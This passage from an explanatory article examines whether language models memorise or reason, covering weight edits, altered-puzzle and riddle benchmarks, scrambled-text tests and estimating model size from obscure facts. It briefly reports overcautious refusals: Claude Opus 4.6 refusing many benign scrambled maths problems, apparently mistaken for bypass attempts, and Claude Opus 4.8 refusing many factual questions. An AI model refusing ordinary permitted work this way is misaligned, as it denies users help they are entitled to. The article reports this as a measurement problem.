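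Dentan and colleagues conclude that models may not really memorise passages after only a few exposures, because many passages that appear to be memorised this way have near-copies in the training data or follow an unnoticed template. However, their networks took only attention weights as input, so they would not have detected any difference in the MLP layers.

### What the weight edit damaged

Both schemes cover only exact wording, so they can't classify a fact that a model can express in many ways. Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence about facts. They removed flat directions from the weights of a few MLP layers in OLMo-2 7B and tested the model on a range of tasks before and after the edit.

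| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edited model could still find an answer in a text, but it had lost some of the answers stored in its weights. Facts survived far better than memorised passages. Length could explain part of this gap, since one wrong token spoils an exact recitation. If the edited model got each token right 95% of the time, it would complete a three-token answer 86% of the time and a 48-token passage 9% of the time. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the model recited only 16% of the historical quotations, even though it had to supply just eight tokens for each.

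The logic scores are also open to misreading. A model that guesses on true-or-false questions gets about half of them right, which limits how far its score can fall. A score above 100% doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning either. In one example from Merullo and colleagues, the edit corrected the model's answer to a true-or-false expression, but the edited model's working still contained mistakes.

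Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by only a few percentage points on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the unedited model on companies and their chief executives. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it came from an earlier model with different training data. Still, the result makes sense because directions that few examples use tend to look flat.

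### Stored sums or a procedure for adding?

In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The same weakness appeared on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. The edit lowered the mathematics score from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

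Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised the answers to many sums, which the edit then removed. Or it may have a general procedure for arithmetic that depends on directions used for little else.

A model could plausibly memorise the answers to sums of small numbers. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a table of their sums would take about 61,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what a model with 7 billion parameters can store. One of the tests used only two-digit addition and subtraction, so a low score on it doesn't show whether the model had memorised the answers or learned to calculate them.

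A general procedure for arithmetic could also look flat, because Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on ordinary training text, where few tokens depend on a sum. Small networks trained on addition can learn such procedures, as the experiments with wrong answers and wave-like patterns showed. Merullo and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies of larger language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models use trigonometry to add, while Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", narrow rules that each help with some sums.

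We can't tell from the edit alone which explanation is right. A better test would include sums of long numbers, which are unlikely to be in any stored table. If the unedited model gets these right and the edit lowers accuracy on them as much as on familiar sums, the edit has damaged a procedure.

### Changing the problem but keeping the rule

Researchers can also test for memorised answers without looking inside a model, by changing a problem so that the same rule gives a different answer. A model that has learned the rule should solve both versions, while one that has only memorised the answer should fail on the new one. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes several ways to do this. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills in new numbers, and for Math-Perturb people rewrite the problems by hand. *ReverseMath* gives the original answer and asks for one of the original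 numbers. The sheep problem would then give the total of 260 sheep and ask how many Seattle has.

In an influential early study, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Each puzzle had a slightly altered version with a different solution. Their memorisation score is

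accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90), or 0.5.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 0.5. The models also got better at new puzzles as they memorised more of the training puzzles. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no new eight-person puzzles before training, but solved 52% after training on 10,000 of them with answers but no working. A random guess would be right once in 256 attempts, so the model must have learned something general.

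A model can fail an altered puzzle without having memorised the original answer. When Xie and colleagues redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models may have ignored the new definition because knights are usually honest in stories, and the memorisation score doesn't distinguish this habit from a stored solution.

That study's scores for models not fine-tuned on the puzzles are now out of date. The best models of 2024, other than OpenAI's o1, solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones. o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles.

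### Riddles and muddy children

Later tests found similar weaknesses in stronger models. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models were nearly perfect on 25 well-known logic puzzles but did much worse than people on 149 altered versions. The models often gave the memorised solution to the original, even though it no longer fitted.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 pairs, each containing a riddle and an altered version with no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. The researchers gave the pairs to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

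| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance dropped the least. On these riddles, 90.8% of their errors came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none.

To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest. The models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence than the drop alone, because it links the failures to the riddles a model had stored. But the models had to answer without extended reasoning, so the results don't show how they would do if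 they could check their first idea before answering.

Most strong models can now solve a familiar puzzle when only its story is changed. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) used a puzzle in which several children may have muddy foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own, and their father announces that at least one is muddy. He then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. If there are two children and only one is muddy, that child sees a clean forehead and knows the answer at once. With more children, they also have to reason from what the others say in each round.

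Gabay and colleagues retold the puzzle with new characters, such as gymnasts who want to know whether they have reached a final. Most models still solved it, but every model's accuracy fell sharply when each character could see only a random selection of the others. Solving that version requires working through the possibilities, whereas the standard puzzle has a short formula for the answer.

They describe success on the retold puzzles as "pattern-based reasoning", in which a model recognises a familiar kind of problem and applies the usual solution. On this view, memorisation is the extreme case, where the model has seen that exact problem before. A formula that works in any story is still a generalisation, but only for problems of that form. The random version is also harder in itself, so the drop doesn't prove that the models lack the underlying logic.

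### Other causes of a lower score

If a model scores lower on altered problems than on the originals, its original score was a poor guide to how it would do on the altered ones. The drop is good evidence of memorisation only if the two versions are equally difficult. The evidence is stronger if the model's wrong answers match the solutions to the original problems, or if the drop is larger for problems the model can recite.

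Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that changing a problem's numbers tests arithmetic as well as logic. The edited OLMo model, for example, would fail many altered sheep problems even though it could still plan the solution. The researchers therefore changed only the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept the mathematics the same. They applied 13 reversible changes, such as reversing the word order or mixing two problems together. The prompt explained how to undo each change where necessary.

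| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score fell mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to bypass its safeguards. Some open models had trouble with text broken into single characters, since they normally process longer pieces. An answer also counted as wrong if the model ran out of its 32,000-token limit. A model could fail in any of these ways without having memorised the answers.

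A small drop doesn't rule out memorisation here either, because a model that unscrambles the text could then recall the answer to the original problem. This test therefore measures how well models cope with unusual text. Changing the answer is a better way to detect memorised solutions.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure museum by reasoning. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, and the model's other knowledge will barely reduce that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses such facts to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. If a model can store at most 2 bits per parameter, for example, one that stores 2 trillion bits of facts needs at least a trillion parameters.

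Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 1,311. Many ask for founding years or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li then tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to their accuracy against the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and the line accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

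To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds the point on the line that matches its accuracy. This assumes that the model can't work out the answers and that closed models follow the same line as open ones. The estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter explains why accuracy should depend on size, but the line comes from the test results.

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy changes the estimated size by about 16%, and a difference of eight points changes it roughly threefold. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate.

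| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74–753 billion |

Estimates above a trillion parameters are less certain than their intervals imply, because only two of the open models are that large. Refusals can also make a model look smaller than it is. The estimates for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, but the later version refused to answer far more often. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds. These aren't strict bounds, because the method can also overestimate size. It put Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490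 billion.

Whether a model knows a fact about a subject depends on how often that fact appears in text. For a sample of 78 questions, the share of models that answered correctly correlated at 0.77 with the number of views of the subject's English Wikipedia page. But fame helps less with details. For prominent subjects, the models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year only 47% of the time. Every article about a famous bridge includes its name, but few mention when it opened. This fits the finding that the weight edit damaged rare facts more.

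Li also compared open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the obscure facts rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that rely more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to get better reasoning from the same number of weights, but Li found no sign that they can fit in more facts. This doesn't prove that weights can't store facts more efficiently, because developers of newer models may have put more effort into reasoning than into obscure facts.
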